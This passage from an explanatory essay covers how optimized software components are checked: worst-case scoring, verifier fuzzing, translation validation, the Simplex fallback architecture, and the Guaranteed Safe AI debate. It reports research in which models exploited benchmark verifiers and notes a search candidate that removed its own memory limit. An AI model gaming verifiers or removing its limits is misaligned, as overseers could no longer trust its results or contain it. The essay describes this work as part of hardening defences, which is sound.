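The constraint also has to cover every environment the contract allows, not just those that occur in testing. Worst-case scoring ranks a candidate by its lowest score across all environments that satisfy the assumption, whereas ordinary testing averages its scores over a sample. The two-slot server does well on average with undemanding clients, but its worst case is a client with four outstanding requests, which the contract allows. Similarly, a client with a 12-millisecond timeout would be scored against a storage service that takes the full 50 milliseconds its guarantee permits.

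Random sampling is a poor way to find a candidate's lowest score across environments, because it can easily miss a rare environment that exposes a fault. A second search can instead select environments that lower the score. For small finite-state components, a model checker can cover every environment. Otherwise, the second search may miss the worst environment, which would leave the candidate's score too high.

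Testing every candidate in 100 environments also takes 100 times as long as testing it in one. A component chosen for its worst-case performance may be slow in ordinary use. One compromise is to require correct behavior in every allowed environment and then rank the candidates by their typical speed. Environments that violate the written assumption still don't affect the score.

### Attacking the verifier before the search does

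All this depends on the verifier measuring what its designers intended. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing them with wrong answers and counting how many they accept. Ray wrote verifiers with common mistakes, along with stricter versions. A faulty math checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly brought it to zero. A faulty code checker accepted 56%, but none once it ignored printed text and ran hidden tests.

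Those percentages describe mistakes that Ray planted, but one verifier in public use had a related weakness. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on the answer format its users expect. A stricter checker rejected all 60 wrong answers and accepted all 40 correct ones, but it could parse only 76% of the answers, while math-verify could parse 90%. A third tool rejected every wrong answer it received, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Fuzzing therefore has to include correct answers too, because a verifier that accepts nothing has no false positives.

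Verifiers for AI agents are harder to protect, because an agent may be able to alter the files or programs that the verifier uses. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They found exploitable verifiers in 409 tasks, or 22%. This figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat without being told to try. The models couldn't read the verifiers' code, so they may have missed other exploitable tasks.

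Zeng and colleagues then had weaker models repair verifiers so that stronger models could not exploit them. Their method first moves the verifier to a separate environment and copies over only the outputs it needs to judge. One agent then attacks the verifier with full access to its code, and another repairs it. A repair takes effect only if known correct solutions still pass and a new agent can solve the task honestly. The attacks then resume on the repaired version.

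GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench this way. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attempted them, with these success rates per attempt:

| | Original | Verifier separated | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without seeing the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

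Without the checks on repairs, the success rate of attacks by a model that could see the code fell further, to 57.5%. But the pass rate of honest solutions also fell, to 71.2%, because the repairs had started to reject correct work.

Even after up to 15 rounds of repair, an informed attacker usually succeeded. Hiding the verifier's code, as Google advises, helps, but over a long search the verifier's scores also reveal information about it. In Ray's experiments, randomly trying prepared answers usually fooled a faulty verifier within two attempts. Repair therefore makes loopholes rarer but doesn't provide a guarantee that a neighboring component's proof could use.

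### Proving that the winner matches the original

Once a search has chosen a winner, engineers can check that output instead of asking whether the optimizer is trustworthy. *Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli and two colleagues proposed for compilers in 1998, does this by proving that each optimized program behaves like its source. The optimizer can be arbitrarily complicated because each proof covers only one pair of programs.

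A binary search can compute the middle of a range as (low + high) / 2 or as low + (high − low) / 2. A validator that treats the numbers as mathematical integers would prove the two equal, apart from rounding conventions. A validator that models 32-bit integers would find a counterexample. With low at 1.5 billion and high at 2 billion, the second version gives 1.75 billion, but the sum in the first wraps round to a negative number. If the source uses the second version and a search replaces it with the first, validation with the 32-bit model fails, even if no test used such a large array.

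If a proof shows that the winning program always returns the same results as the source program, the winner satisfies the source's contract. The proof also covers behavior that callers rely on but the contract omits, such as returning the first occurrence of a value. This method is therefore well suited to a search that starts from a working program. Human experts did a version of this by hand when they confirmed AlphaEvolve's neural-network code for all inputs.

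No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Validators work best when the optimized program keeps roughly the structure of its source, so they may be inconclusive when a search finds a completely different algorithm. Large replacements take planning. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how engineers spent four years using Dafny to build a new authorization engine for AWS that behaves like the old one. AWS calls the engine a billion times per second. The engineers deployed it in 2024 without incident, and report that they can now optimize it with confidence that existing behavior won't change.

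Equivalence also preserves the source's mistakes, and it depends on which behavior the language defines. A validator that follows the C standard would approve when the compilers delete overflow checks. Equal outputs also don't guarantee equal timing, so an equivalent program can still leak secrets or overload neighboring components.

### Switching to a simpler component

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a system use a component that is too complex to validate. It combines this component, which performs well, with a simple fallback that has a proof and a monitor that switches to the fallback before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

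Suppose a search has produced a driving controller, and a monitor can switch from it to a fallback that just brakes at 5 meters per second squared. At 20 meters per second, the vehicle needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. But the monitor has to switch before a stationary obstacle is that close, because if it checks every tenth of a second, the controller might accelerate between checks. At an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, the vehicle would travel another 2.01 meters and reach 20.2 meters per second, from which it needs 40.8 meters to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch if the obstacle is less than about 43 meters away.

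The proof is an induction over the checks. If the fallback can stop the vehicle now, and the monitor lets the optimized controller continue only when the fallback could still stop the vehicle at the next check, then the vehicle never reaches a state from which it can't stop. The argument depends only on the limits on acceleration and braking and on an accurate distance, so it holds regardless of how the controller works.

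Those are still assumptions, and they can be wrong. On a wet road where the brakes provide only 3 meters per second squared of deceleration, stopping takes 67 meters, so the 43-meter threshold is too short. If the distance comes from the same camera network as the controller's other information, one error can affect both the controller and the monitor. A monitor also can't check a liveness property unless engineers replace it with a deadline.

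The architecture also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is often safe for a car, but a database that stops responding may bring down everything that uses it. An automatic safeguard prolonged the AWS outage of October 2025. Like any other component, the fallback and the mechanism that switches to it need contracts with the parts of the system they interact with.

### Enforcing an assumption

A more direct approach is to make the assumption true. The two-slot server works as long as no more than 2 requests are outstanding. Engineers could put a small gate in front of it to hold back any further request until the server replies. A proof that the gate works discharges the server's assumption for every client, including those not yet written. The drawback is that some requests have to wait.

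A retry budget can prevent an overload from sustaining itself. The overloaded service in the earlier example could handle 100 requests per second and normally received 80. If clients limit retries to 10% of their original requests, the service receives at most 88 attempts per second and recovers as soon as its full capacity returns. But some requests that another retry would have rescued now fail.

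However, the budgets have to be set together. If three layers of software each add 10%, the load grows by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33, and 80 requests become more than 106. A limit of 7% per layer keeps the total at about 98. A search on any single layer leaves out this calculation, but a contract that lists the budget makes it possible.

Memory limits and reserved cache shares work the same way. They stop one service from pushing out another's data, but reserved space sits idle when its owner doesn't need it. The separate environment that Zeng and colleagues gave their verifiers is also a form of isolation, and in the table above it accounted for much of the fall in uninformed attacks.

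Isolation covers only the channels someone has closed. Two programs with separate shares of a cache, for example, may still heat the same processor. The code that enforces a limit also joins the trusted base unless it has been proved correct. In one search that Cheng and colleagues ran, a candidate removed its own memory limit, so a limit has to be outside the part that the search can change.

### Guaranteed safe AI

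The most ambitious version of these ideas applies them to AI systems as a whole. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

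In contract terms, the world model is the assumption and the safety specification is the guarantee. The assumption is larger than in an ordinary contract and may have to cover roads, laboratories or people.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out two critics. One of them, Andrew Dickson, objects that nobody can write such an assumption, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from. Even with those rules, he argues, engineers would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than they can collect. The other critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, makes the same point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one kind of proposal would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

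Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had described the proposal too strictly. A safety specification can include probabilities, so the aim is to bound the rate of harm, not to rule harm out. The tests in *ScenicProver* gave a bound of this kind for a braking system. But such a bound still assumes a distribution of situations, so allowing probabilities reduces the modeling problem without removing it.

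Another reply is that a world model can overestimate what might happen, as long as it leaves nothing out. A model that allows any braking strength between 3 and 8 meters per second squared covers wet and dry roads, so a proof that uses it holds for both. It is hard to make the model broad enough to be true but narrow enough to prove something useful. If it allowed for brakes that don't work at all, no moving vehicle could be proved safe. One critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, but thought runtime monitoring an excellent idea. The same discussion includes the question of how anyone would construct such a model for human psychology, which an AI system might learn to exploit.

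For a vehicle, engineers can measure braking on many surfaces and add a margin. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways to manipulate a person, so the objection is much stronger for manipulation. The two sides disagree less about software, where a programming language and an instruction set already supply much of the world model. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

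Defenders also predicted that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce, and the machine-written proofs of a compression library and of Fermat's Last Theorem show that it has. The systems built since the proposal mostly apply this to software. *SpecGuard* checks programming tasks, and Biyani and Dvijotham cite the proposal as related work. *Containment Verification* uses specifications written by a language model to seek guarantees that don't depend on whether an AI system shares its users' goals. Neither requires a model of biology or of human behavior, so their success doesn't answer Dickson's objection. Easier proofs help once a world model exists, but a proof can't show that the model is complete.
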